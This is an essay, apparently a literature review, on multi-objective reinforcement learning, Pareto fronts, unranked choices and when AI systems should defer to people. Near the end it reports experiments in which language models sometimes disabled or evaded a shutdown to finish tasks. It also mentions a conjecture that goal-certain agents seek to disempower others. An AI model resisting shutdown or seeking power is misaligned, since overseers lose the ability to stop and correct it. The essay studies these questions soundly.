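*A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) uses a different formula to avoid these jumps. It starts from an ideal point that is at least as good as anything attainable on each objective, here (10, 10). It multiplies a policy's shortfall from the ideal on each objective by a weight, then selects the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With weights of 70/30, the best mixture gives (7, 3), which has shortfalls of 3 and 7, because 70 per cent of 3 equals 30 per cent of 7. Kubo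 and colleagues use a smoothed version of this formula and prove that each set of positive weights then leads to exactly one undominated value, that this value changes gradually as the weights change, and that the weights can reach every point on the front.

Unlike the ministry's weights, weights of 70/30 here control how the shortfalls compare and do not imply that a unit of electricity is worth more than two units of irrigation. The result also depends on the ideal point, which must be estimated from data in realistic problems. If the agent mistakenly put the ideal for irrigation at 20 instead of 10, equal weights would lead it to choose (0, 10) instead of (5, 5).

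The proofs cover problems small enough to list every situation in a table. Kubo and colleagues also built a neural-network version and tested it on eight simulated tasks from the standard MO-Gymnasium collection. It had the best average rank among recent methods on hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible values a front dominates.

### Who makes the trade-off?

Most designers fix the weights before training. Hayes and colleagues describe the usual process, in which an engineer attaches rewards and penalties to events, trains the agent, looks at what it does, and adjusts the numbers until the behaviour is acceptable. The engineer therefore makes a trade-off that may properly belong to a government, without seeing the alternatives. The effects of weights are also hard to predict. In the reservoir example, raising the weight on electricity from 51 to 99 per cent doesn't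 alter the result, but raising it from 49 to 51 changes it completely.

A second approach is to compute the front first and let the people responsible choose from it. Dimitris Bertsimas and his co-authors applied this idea to donated livers in the United States, where rules for distributing them have to balance efficiency against fairness between patients in different places. They used simulation to find and remove dominated rules, leaving people to choose among the rest. With invented figures, the choice might look like this:

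| Rule | Deaths on the waiting list per year | Gap in access between regions |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1,100 | 6 |
| Q | 1,150 | 3 |
| R | 1,180 | 5 |
| S | 1,300 | 2 |

Q beats R on both counts, so nobody needs to consider R. Moving from P to Q halves the gap but adds 50 deaths a year, while moving from Q to S narrows it by only one more point and adds another 150. A committee can debate those trade-offs without agreeing on what a point of regional fairness is worth, but it has to trust the simulation. An error of 3 per cent in the predicted deaths could put R back on the Pareto front. R might also belong there if it did better on something the simulation left out, such as access for children.

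A committee can review four rules, but not 4,000. For large fronts, Hayes and colleagues describe methods that ask the user to compare pairs of policies and use the answers to estimate the user's scoring formula. The estimate can use the fact that more of any objective is never worse. The user still makes the trade-off, though in small steps and partly through a statistical model.

The third approach trains one policy that takes the weights as an input. The user can then change the weights while the system is running, without retraining it. Hayes and colleagues suggest this flexibility for military purchasing, where a new government may inherit plans made under different priorities. But the user controls only part of the trade-off, because the developer has already chosen the objectives, how to measure them and which weights to train on.

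Some researchers treat each objective as an agent and choose an action by having these agents vote or bargain, without involving a person. Hayes and colleagues reject this as an unfounded heuristic for finding the trade-off a user wants. They argue that voting rules designed for people with separate interests ignore that objectives can differ in importance and that one may be worth little without another.

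### Language models with adjustable weights

Developers of language models mostly use the first approach. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the system learns to maximise a single reward derived from human raters' preferences between answers. The raters therefore make many of the trade-offs, such as those between safety and helpfulness, following whatever instructions the developer gave them. Even pipelines with several rewards mostly combine them into a weighted sum, and *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that each new set of weights requires retraining.

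In 2023, Alexandre Ramé and colleagues proposed "rewarded soups", an early way to avoid retraining. A developer trains one copy of the model for each reward, then averages the copies' parameters in the proportions the user wants. More recent methods train a single model to respond to different weightings of the rewards.

Lee and Cho (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, present MAESTRO, a method for training a model to balance competing objectives such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The prompt includes a set of weights for the objectives, and the model learns to produce answers that suit them. A developer has to decide which weights to train on. If most of the training uses balanced weights, the model may do badly for a user who cares almost entirely about harmlessness. MAESTRO draws the weights at random but keeps shifting the draw towards those on which the current model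 performs worst. Lee and Cho report that its largest improvements over training on a fixed distribution are for the weights that a fixed distribution leaves undertrained.

Anyone using such a method has to decide when a shortfall under one set of weights is worse than a shortfall under another. The ministry faced the same difficulty with minimax regret. A user with common priorities might reasonably ask why the developer spent so much training on rare ones.

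*Beyond Compromise* (2026) tests another method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus, on a public dataset of conversations released by Anthropic. One experiment moves the weights on two objectives in steps from 10/90 to 90/10, and the scores shift in the expected directions. The sample answers become more detailed as the weight on helpfulness rises. Another experiment uses three objectives (harmlessness, humour and helpfulness) and measures the front's hypervolume, its spread, its distance from a reference front, and how closely the results follow the requested weights. The paper also tests the method with noisy rewards.

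Other researchers keep a single policy but change how it learns. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment* adjusts the weights during training to reach trade-offs that fixed weights would miss. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that fixed weights also waste training effort, because the model keeps training on the easier objectives after it already does well on them. It instead ranks results by Pareto dominance during training, without adding up their scores. In both cases the user gets a better-trained model but cannot adjust the trade-off between objectives.

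The claim that fixed weights miss part of the Pareto front needs qualifying. A developer could train two models and choose between them at random for each question, which would fill in any hollow in the average scores. But if one model is helpful and unsafe and the other is safe and useless, no user would get an answer that was both fairly helpful and fairly safe. A reported front of average rewards cannot distinguish this mixture from a model that balances the objectives in every answer, so it is a poor guide to whether the trade-off is acceptable to users, who read individual answers.

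The mathematician David Blackwell proved that a player whose payoffs are vectors can, under certain conditions, steer the average payoff into a target set. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell* explains how researchers have applied this result to language models, using people's undominated trade-offs as the target. It adds that the guarantee does not carry over directly to systems in use. The guarantee requires a convex target and an exact best response at each step, whereas neural networks learn approximate responses.

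### How many objectives can a front cover?

The reservoir's front has three points, but most fronts are much larger, and they tend to grow quickly as unrelated objectives are added. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that the full set can become "prohibitively large to learn and to retrieve". Hayes and colleagues mention a study that considered seventeen objectives for buying a tank.

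A developer who tries every set of weights in steps of 10 per cent needs 11 sets for two objectives, 66 for three, 1,001 for five, 92,378 for ten and more than 5 million for seventeen. Optimistic linear support needs far fewer because it skips weights that cannot lead to a new solution. A single model conditioned on the weights avoids storing a separate policy for each set, but it has to perform well on weights it was not trained on.

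The language-model experiments in *Beyond Compromise* use up to three objectives, and the paper shows the three-objective front as a series of two-dimensional plots. These are easy to misread because each plot leaves out one objective. On a plot of the first two, an answer that scores (5, 5, 9) looks worse than one that scores (6, 6, 1), although neither dominates the other. Ten objectives would require 45 plots. As objectives are added, the front will therefore probably become unmanageable for users before it does for computers, unless users can say which objectives they care about or rule out some of the weights.

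### A person's opportunities as a front

A front can also describe the opportunities open to one person. In *Capability Theory inspired tools for aiding policy design*, Fayard, Mazri and Tsoukiàs use this idea to make Sen's capability set computable. Their model starts with the activities a person could fit into a day, such as working, running or visiting a museum. Each activity uses private resources such as time and money, and may require shared ones such as roads and parks. It also changes the person's health and pleasure, by amounts that vary from person to person. In their example, an hour's run raises Alice's health by six points but lowers her pleasure by two, while it raises Bob's health by three and his pleasure by four. A computer then finds the combinations of health and pleasure that each can reach, and discards the dominated ones.

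Sen's capability set also includes the dominated combinations. Fayard and colleagues leave them out because they assume nobody would choose them if the model included every dimension that matters to the person. They discuss Sen's example of someone who fasts for political reasons. Fasting is dominated if the model covers only nutrition and health, but it may not be dominated if the model also covers political expression. They accept that no practical model can include every dimension that matters to a person, so the front is only an approximation.

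They use the model to compare two losses. Closing the road between home and work doesn't affect Bob, who has no car, and reduces Alice's opportunities only slightly. Losing the park affects both of them much more, mainly because they can no longer reach the highest levels of health. A simple cost-benefit analysis values the two losses almost equally. Closing the road adds half an hour to each of Alice's eight weekly drives, which costs 3.77 euros a day at 0.11 euros a minute. Losing the park costs about 3.75 euros a day, based on the price of a gym membership and the carbon its trees absorb. Different prices would have separated the two totals, so the near-tie is weak evidence against cost-benefit analysis in general. The model's main advantage is that it shows which opportunities each person loses.

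Someone who wants to choose between public programmes this way has to compare whole fronts. The safest rule is dominance between sets, much as Fleurbaey defined it. One front is higher than another if, for every point on the lower front, it has a point at least as good, but not the reverse. Any citizen who prefers more of each dimension would then be at least as well off choosing from the higher front. But this rule leaves many pairs of fronts unranked. *A framework for expected capability sets* (Fayard, Ríos Insua and Tsoukiàs, 2024) gives an example with two sets of opportunities, here called K and L. K offers a choice between (2, 7) and (3, 4), and L offers a choice between (4, 3) and (7, 2). Neither set dominates the other.

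Fayard, Mazri and Tsoukiàs consider two ways to go further. One is to measure the area that each front dominates, called its hypervolume. K and L tie because both dominate an area of 18, even though K is good for people who care about the second dimension and L for people who care about the first. Similarly, an algorithm with a higher hypervolume may give a particular user no better option.

The other way is to choose a reference point and score each set by how far it falls short of that point or exceeds it. With (2, 6) as the reference, K scores better because it contains (2, 7), while L falls short by 3. With (6, 2) as the reference, the result is reversed. Even with the reference fixed, optimistic and pessimistic versions of the score rank two sets in opposite orders in the paper's example. Fayard and colleagues also worry that a client who receives a score will ignore the front, which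 is meant to show what the score leaves out.

Uncertainty raises the same problem as the coin toss. Suppose a flood has an even chance of happening, and a citizen will have K if it does and L if it doesn't. Averaging each point of K with each point of L gives a set that includes (4.5, 4.5), halfway between (2, 7) and (7, 2). But whether or not the flood comes, the citizen can't have (4.5, 4.5) or anything as good on both dimensions. The 2024 paper therefore requires that, for every point in a combined set, the citizen can do at least as well on both dimensions in at least one state of the world. If the citizen can do at least as well as some point in every state, as with (3, 3), the combined set must also include something at least as good as that point.

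In this framework, the policy maker tries to expand people's opportunities and leaves the choice between health and pleasure to each citizen. This avoids imposing one set of weights on everyone's life, but the policy maker still faces trade-offs between people, since a limited budget may pay for either a road that helps Alice more or a park that helps Bob more.

### Is a single reward enough?

In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that maximising reward could be enough to produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence. Peter Vamplew and his co-authors replied in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022) that a single number cannot account for some aspects of intelligence, and that even where scalar reward can produce intelligent behaviour, it is too risky a basis for building systems that act ethically. The two papers partly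 address different questions, since a single reward might produce a very capable agent without giving people a good way to decide what it should do.

Vamplew also co-wrote the guide by Hayes and colleagues, which gives five reasons for keeping objectives separate. Four are practical: engineers searching for the right weights see only a few of the possible results, they end up making other people's decisions, decisions are hard to explain with a single number, and preferences change. To illustrate the problem of explanation, the guide describes a robot that breaks a vase. With a single reward, the robot can report only that swerving would have reduced the expected total by 3.451. With separate objectives, it can report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the dog by half a percentage point. The owner can then tell whether the robot misjudged the risk or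 gave it the wrong importance.

A defender of single rewards can answer some of these points by recording the components separately and training the agent many times with different weights, but that is most of what multi-objective researchers recommend. In the guide's supporting example from engineering, an early study trained a car's clutch controller with one reward that combined speed and smoothness, and got acceptable results. A later study tried several scoring formulas and got better results. The improvement came from comparing alternatives, which is possible with single rewards but easy to neglect.

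The guide's last reason is that some preferences don't fit a single reward that adds up over time. Suppose the operators judge each run by either electricity or irrigation, whichever does worse. An extra unit of irrigation is then worth a lot if the farmers have had little water so far and nothing if they have had plenty, so no fixed daily reward is right. A defender of the single reward can solve this by letting the agent keep running totals and giving it one reward at the end, equal to the smaller total. A single number is then still enough, although the learning problem becomes larger and harder.

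A single reward is not enough for someone who averages the results for each objective before judging them. Suppose two towns need the same water, and the operators think tossing a coin each year is fairer than always favouring one town. Whatever reward a designer attaches to each outcome, the expected reward of the coin toss is the average of the two, so it can't be higher than both. The designer could treat ten years as one long run and reward an even division over the decade, but this wouldn't help if there were only one year's water to allocate.

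A single reward, like any other score, cannot represent operators who consider two policies unranked. An AI system can still act in this case, since a conditioned agent such as Kubo's maximises a single formula once it has received its weights. The case for a vector is strongest before the weights are set, while people are still deciding, and afterwards, when they want to know what they gave up.

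Separate objectives give less protection against harms that nobody has listed. Hayes and colleagues imagine a traffic system that treats a city's air pollution as one objective. The policies on its Pareto front could still send heavy traffic past a school. In their example, people notice the problem on a pollution map, add a separate objective for places such as schools and hospitals, and recompute the front.

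## Can an AI system recognise unranked options, and who should then decide?

A reservoir's operators may consider two policies unranked, but an AI system that controls the gates still has to choose one, and it may do so without detecting that they are unranked. *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, a 2026 conference paper by the philosopher Kangyu Wang, describes two problems. The identification problem is that current AI agents cannot distinguish unranked options from equally good ones. The resolution problem is that an agent that could tell them apart still could not settle the choice by deliberating, the way people sometimes do.

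### Why optimisers find nothing hard

Most agents with several objectives combine them into one number. A self-driving car's planner, for example, scores possible trajectories at each moment by a weighted sum of safety, comfort, progress and energy use, and picks the best. Like any score, this sum cannot represent two trajectories as unranked.

A Pareto front leaves the options on it unranked, including pairs that people rank easily, so an AI system can't rely on it alone to recognise hard choices. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. If preventing atrocities and eating cake are separate objectives, neither option dominates the other, although nobody would find the choice hard.

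The front doesn't separate unranked options from equal ones either. Suppose a shopper can have three apples and four oranges, or one apple and seven oranges. If she values an apple at exactly one and a half oranges, both baskets are worth 8.5 oranges and she is indifferent. If she has no exact exchange rate, the baskets may be unranked. Both baskets are on the front in either case. Wang accepts that the front leaves the choice open, since engineers use it mainly to discard dominated options, but he objects that no later step in the usual methods recovers the distinction between unranked and equal options.

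An agent that picks each of two baskets half the time may be indifferent, short of information or unable to rank them, so randomness doesn't reliably show that a choice is hard. The small-improvement test can rule out indifference but not uncertainty, and Wang concludes that behaviour alone can't identify unranked options.

Language models complicate the argument because they can describe a choice as hard and explain why. Wang replies that a model asked to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona for a holiday is playing the part of a decision-maker, since it predicts text and has no money to save or architecture to enjoy. This reply is more persuasive for a model that gives advice than for one that books the flight. In either case, the traveller needs the model to identify the right choices as hard, and to keep doing so when one option improves slightly. Wang thinks a model could in theory learn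 to predict which choices people find hard, but doubts that anyone could collect suitable data.

He doesn't consider this difference between AI agents and people a fault in itself. Older software never recognised unranked options, and people have used it for decades without complaint. The difference matters more as agents make a wider range of decisions with less supervision. Suppose all the experts a developer consults agree that fairness and efficiency both matter and that no exact ratio between them is correct. An agent that weights the two 50/50 then misrepresents a view on which the experts are unanimous and certain.

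### An ensemble that has to agree

Wang suggests building an agent from several reward models, each giving the objectives slightly different weights. The agent ranks one option above another only if all the models do. He takes the idea from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare the permissible ways of ranking options to the members of a jury. The agent's rule is also Sen's unanimity rule, with reward models in place of admissible weights.

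Engineers already use ensembles of models, but usually combine their outputs by voting. The ministry's programmes illustrate why voting would be inadequate. Suppose three models weight health, education and participation at 60/20/20, 20/60/20 and 20/20/60.

| Comparison | 60/20/20 | 20/60/20 | 20/20/60 | Majority vote | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | B | Tie | Tie | Unranked |
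| A+ against B | A+ | B | A+ | A+ | Unranked |
| A against C | A | A | C | A | Unranked |
| A against D | A | A | A | A | A |

A and B tie in the vote, but A+, which adds a tenth of a point of health to A, beats B. Under unanimity, A+ and B remain unranked, as they should, because such a small improvement should not decide between unranked options.

Wang expects the models to disagree when the rewards for two options fall within a "neighbourhood". But the models also disagree about A and C, whose scores aren't close under any of the weightings. A leads by 2.6 points in the first model and trails by 1 point in the third. An agent that flagged only close scores would miss that disagreement.

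The ensemble will rarely rank two different options as equally good. A model that counts an apple as 1.4 oranges scores the shopper's second basket higher, by 8.4 to 8.2, and one that counts it as 1.6 scores the first higher, by 8.8 to 8.6. The ensemble can represent her indifference only if every model uses a rate of exactly 1.5.

Models that learned their weights from different samples of data may also disagree only because there is too little data. Such a disagreement would be one of Sen's tentative gaps, which more data could close. Wang separates his proposal from robust optimisation, a family of methods for planning under uncertainty. Those methods assume there is one correct set of weights that the planner doesn't know, whereas Wang assumes there may be no correct set. The output looks the same in both cases, so an operator who sees that the models disagree needs to know where the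 weights came from.

Wang presents the ensemble as a conceptual possibility but does not test it, and he expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model. The calculation is the dominance check that decision analysts already use, so the harder part is deciding which weightings the ensemble should include.

### What forced choices hide

A developer could try to learn the weights from people's choices. The usual method is to show an annotator two answers from a language model and ask which is better. Benavoli and colleagues object that annotators generally have no way to say they can't compare the answers, so they have to choose even when their values conflict.

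Suppose answer X scores 8 for helpfulness and 4 for caution, and answer Y scores 4 and 8. An annotator thinks helpfulness should get between 40 and 60 per cent of the weight. Each time she has to choose, she settles on a weight in that range, with every weight equally likely, so she picks each answer half the time. A system that assumes she has one fixed score for each answer will estimate that X and Y are about equally good and treat her reversals as errors.

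If X's helpfulness rises to 8.2, she will pick X about 56 per cent of the time. The system will estimate that X is slightly better, and if it maximises that estimate, it will give users X every time, as if she firmly preferred it, even though she cannot rank the two answers.

Her apparent errors follow a pattern, because she never reverses herself when one answer is both more helpful and more cautious than the other. Benavoli and colleagues assume that her weight varies a little around a typical value, and show that the resulting noise grows with the conflict between her two scores. Carelessness would produce errors in the easy comparisons too. A researcher could look for this difference by asking her the same questions repeatedly, but couldn't find it in a dataset with one answer per question. As Wang observes, a single choice of Lisbon over Barcelona could reflect an existing preference,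 an arbitrary pick or a preference the traveller formed while deciding.

As a remedy, Benavoli and colleagues propose to let people keep both options and to learn several scores from their answers. In a small demonstration, they simulated a person with two hidden scores for each option and gave the learning system 100 of her choices. Offered options with scores of (9.47, 3.05) and (7.25, 1.79), she kept only the first. Offered (9.47, 3.05) and (9.1, 8.88), she kept both. The system recovered the two scores well enough to reproduce this pattern of choices.

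Like the Pareto front, this method compares options by dominance, but each hidden score could be a complete weighting of all the basic dimensions, such as helpfulness, rather than a single dimension. Dominance across the scores then means that all the weightings rank the options the same way. The Holocaust and the cake cause no difficulty, because every reasonable weighting ranks them in the same order.

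It is less clear what people mean when they keep both options. They may be unable to rank them, or the options may be too similar to tell apart, and Benavoli and colleagues need separate models for the two cases. Some existing systems let people answer that they are unsure or indifferent. Eckersley (2019) points out in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that these systems treat such answers as uninformative or as meaning that the options are about equal. He wants a further interpretation, that the person is torn between objectives.

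Adding a button for that answer may not be enough. Wang doubts that most people could reliably distinguish being torn from being indifferent or unsure, and he thinks relying on a few experts who can would be undemocratic. A follow-up question might avoid some of this difficulty. If an annotator declines to choose between X and Y, the developer could ask her to compare Y with a slightly improved X. If she declines again, she probably didn't consider the original X and Y equal. She doesn't need to learn any philosophy to answer. However, she may still be unsure rather than torn, and the developer has to pay for the extra question.

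Trying to recognise unranked options is useful only if people's preferences are sometimes incomplete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments by Cettolin and Riedl and by Nielsen and Rigotti as evidence that they are.

### Impossibility theorems and incomplete objectives

Eckersley has another reason for wanting AI systems to leave some options unranked. Philosophers who study population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different people exist, have found attractive principles that no ranking can satisfy together. One set of principles, from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, leads to a contradiction in four steps:

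- Start with a population in which everyone lives extremely well. Making their lives slightly better and adding people whose lives are barely good does not make things worse.
- If enough people are added, it is at least as good for everyone to have the same welfare, at a level that is still very low but slightly above that of the added people.
- Raising everyone in this equal population a little, to a level that is still very low, makes things better.
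- The original population is at least as good as any population in which everyone's welfare is very low, including the one just reached.

The first three steps lead from the original population to a better one, but according to the fourth, that population is not better. Eckersley proves that a system can escape such a cycle by leaving comparisons open, but it must leave open at least two. If it accepted three of the steps in full, transitivity would determine the ranking of the remaining pair. A system could leave the original population unranked against all the larger ones, which would leave the first and last steps open and keep the middle two.

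His other theorem covers systems that give a probability that one outcome is better than another. Any complete ranking violates at least one of the four steps, so the probabilities of violating each step must add up to at least 1. At least one of them must therefore be a quarter or more. For a cycle of n steps, at least one must be 1/n or more.

The theorems show how much a system must leave open to avoid rejecting any of the principles outright, but not that it should keep them all. Some philosophers would give one up. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into a powerful system while the public and the experts disagree. His examples are weapons, software that informs prison sentences, and tools that allocate money or doctors' time within a health service. These uses seldom raise the question of how many people should exist, but he expects similar conflicts between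 goods such as freedom, fairness and knowledge.

Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives won't unless the others threaten a wide range of those objectives. He doesn't prove either claim. The second is doubtful, because control over money and institutions would help an agent promote health, education and participation. If every weighting favours having more power, an agent that follows the unanimity rule will seek it.

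### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone deciding whether to stay in a democratic country where she risks severe poverty or move to one that offers material security but no political freedom. She may have no preference between the two for an AI system to satisfy. They argue that AI systems should instead meet standards appropriate to their social role, such as that of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards.

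Wang objects that the standards for a role can leave options unranked too. A system that allocates organs should save lives and treat regions fairly, but its role does not determine how many lives a given gain in fairness is worth.

The objection is correct, but an AI system's role can determine who decides even when the options are unranked. A good assistant would explain what emigrating involves and leave the decision to the person whose life it is. This doesn't help the organ allocator as much, because its decisions affect thousands of patients and no single patient has the authority to make them.

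In a later proposal, *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) focus on people's reasons. They observe that a preference ranking can record that one group puts free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse, but not why. They want AI systems to use "thick models of value", which keep the justifications so that people can argue about them and apply them to new cases. These justifications could help show which weightings belong in an ensemble, but Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

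### Could the system settle the choice itself?

Wang counts a hard choice as resolved only if the agent comes to prefer one option through deliberation, without learning any new facts. He borrows an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student was torn between joining the Free French forces and caring for his mother. Like Chang's would-be clarinettist, the student might decide after long thought what matters most to him, whereas a coin toss would settle what he does without making him prefer it.

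Wang argues that no known AI agent can do the same, because it would have to change its own objectives. Some systems adjust their reward functions, but within a framework that people designed for their own purposes. He relies on experts in taking it as fact that this falls far short of human autonomy, and doesn't claim to prove it.

It is doubtful that anyone should want such an agent. If the ministry's software resolved the choice between A and B by deciding that health matters more than education, it would have taken a political decision that belongs to someone else. Wang himself warns that an agent that can revise its objectives may drift away from ours, that its decisions will be harder to interpret, and that some trade-offs may be for people alone to make. His main argument for such an agent is that it could be accountable for a hard choice only if it had resolved the choice itself,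 but he acknowledges that most philosophers doubt that AI agents can be accountable at all.

### When is it worth asking a person?

Chang objects that current AI always finds one option better than, worse than or equal to another, and she proposes a fourth result, in which the system leaves the decision to a human (The Dartmouth, *Oxford professor Ruth Chang discusses AI and human values*, 2024). Wang quotes a 2024 chapter in which Chang writes that in hard choices "a machine should halt its processing and await human input". The proposal fits her view that people, unlike a coin, can create reasons by committing themselves to one of two options on a par.

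How often a system should ask depends partly on how reliable the answers are. Benavoli and colleagues study an assistant that can carry out an action, do nothing, or propose the action to a person who allows or blocks it. Suppose a customer-service system is considering an immediate refund. It estimates that the refund is equally likely to be worth 3 or −1 to the company, and doing nothing is worth 0. Going ahead is worth 1 on average. Asking a supervisor who is always right is worth 1.5, because she will block the bad refunds. If she is wrong 10 per cent of the time, asking is worth 1.3, and at 30 per cent it is worth 0.9. The system should therefore ask only if her error rate is below 25 per cent.

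If the system were certain that the refund was worth 1, asking could not improve the result. Benavoli and colleagues prove a general version of this and check it in 1,000 simulations. An assistant that used only its single best estimate of the person's values never deferred to her, while assistants that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

Forced choices distort this calculation because they make a supervisor look least reliable where her values conflict, so the system has least reason to consult her about the choices that Chang would leave to her. Benavoli and colleagues instead let her say that options are incomparable, and their assistant compares options by dominance across several scores. Deferring to a rational person is then never dominated, which permits the assistant to ask but doesn't always require it to. The person in their model also follows Bewley's inertia rule, keeping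 the status quo unless the proposal is better. Unranked proposals therefore always fail, which favours whoever benefits from the status quo.

The burden of asking also matters. If it is equivalent to a loss of 0.6, asking the perfect supervisor is worth only 0.9, and the system should go ahead without her. Companies can also have an incentive to make an assistant ask too much. Benavoli and colleagues describe a "corporate" strategy, in which the assistant proposes whatever the person is most likely to approve, even if the improvement is tiny. This generates many messages, which benefits a company that charges by use.

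Deferring also requires the system to accept the answer. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments by Schlatter and others on language models such as Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. While working through a series of tasks, the models received a warning that starting the next one would trigger a shutdown. Some models sometimes disabled or evaded the shutdown to finish the tasks. Most were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence, than when it was in the user's message. These results concern a direct instruction to stop, so they are weak evidence about whether models would consult anyone over unranked options, but a model that ignores an explicit instruction to stop can't be trusted to respect a subtler decision.

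### Driving and organ allocation

Asking one person is only one way to settle an unranked choice. The system's owners could also consult the people it affects, agree on a rule beforehand, or let the system pick at random.

| Method | Time needed | Questions | Suitable stakes | Who is accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask one person | Seconds to days | One for each unranked choice | High, if the choice is hers to make | The person, if she had time to think |
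| Consult those affected | Months or years | Many, but only once for each policy | High and shared by many people | The body that adopts the result |
| Follow an agreed rule | Almost none when it applies | None until someone revises the rule | High or low, if the case was foreseeable | Whoever adopted the rule |
| Pick at random | Almost none | None | Low, or high if equal chances are fair | Whoever authorised the draw |

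A self-driving car cannot refer most unranked choices to its driver. Suppose its planner chooses a trajectory ten times a second and finds one choice in a thousand unranked. It would refer 36 choices an hour to the driver. At 100 kilometres an hour, the car would travel nearly 140 metres if the driver took five seconds to answer. Wang raises this objection to Chang's proposal, noting that constant handovers would be dangerous and would defeat the purpose of a self-driving car.

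A random pick is fast enough for the car, but its planner should then keep to that pick unless new information makes another option better. If the planner could pass an obstacle on either side and picked again at random at every step, the car might swerve back and forth and hit the obstacle.

Rules are more predictable, although the simplest ones fail. Benavoli and colleagues recommend strict priority for shutdown commands. The system would choose an option that obeys the command over any that doesn't, and consider its task only to break ties. A large bonus for obeying would not guarantee obedience. If obeying were worth 100 points and each task 30, a system with four tasks left would gain by disobeying. But strict priority for "do not kill" would keep a car parked for ever, because every journey carries some risk of killing someone. Driving requires trading off risk against other goods.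 According to Wang, engineers currently use test scenarios to tune the weights in this trade-off, and nobody claims that the results are a defensible judgement about who should bear the risk.

Organ allocation appears to leave people more time to decide, but only when they are choosing the allocation rule. A donated liver deteriorates quickly, so the system has to rank the waiting patients as soon as it becomes available. The liver-allocation simulations left officials with several undominated rules, and officials can spend months choosing among them, because one decision covers every organ until the next revision. Car makers and regulators could do the same with the weights for driving, and consult cyclists and pedestrians as well as car buyers.

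Consultation could leave more pairs of policies unranked, because patients who live far from a transplant centre may defend reasonable weightings that officials hadn't considered. Its results can also become outdated. Edelman and colleagues point out that democratic feedback and regulation take years or decades, while technology changes much faster.

The methods also differ in who is responsible for the result. Wang suggests that randomising partly releases an agent from accountability, because its own values no longer explain the result. Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that such gaps in responsibility are sometimes welcome, and that one advantage of autonomous machines is that they let us accept some of them. A doctor who must choose between two equally urgent patients might well be grateful for a lottery, but the hospital is still responsible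 for deciding to use one and for checking that the patients were equally urgent.

Tech Policy Press' *Should we leave it to AI to make our hard choices* argues that whether to delegate a choice should depend on its structure and the values involved, not on the stakes. Structure does determine whether there is an unranked choice to delegate, but the stakes help to determine whether it is worth interrupting a person to make it. Choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona can have the same structure as the choice that Sartre's student faced, yet most travellers would be happy to let a machine pick the city.

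A system could ask people less often by reusing their earlier answers, but it would have to record whether each answer was a preference or a pick between unranked options. In the invented liver figures, rule Q causes 50 more deaths a year than rule P and narrows the gap in access between regions by three points. Suppose a committee considers the two unranked and picks Q. If the system stores this as a preference, it will infer that a point of regional fairness is worth at least about 17 deaths, and discard every weighting that puts it lower. After a few more picks, it may have narrowed the weights so far that it rarely needs to ask, although the committee never agreed to any of those exchange rates.
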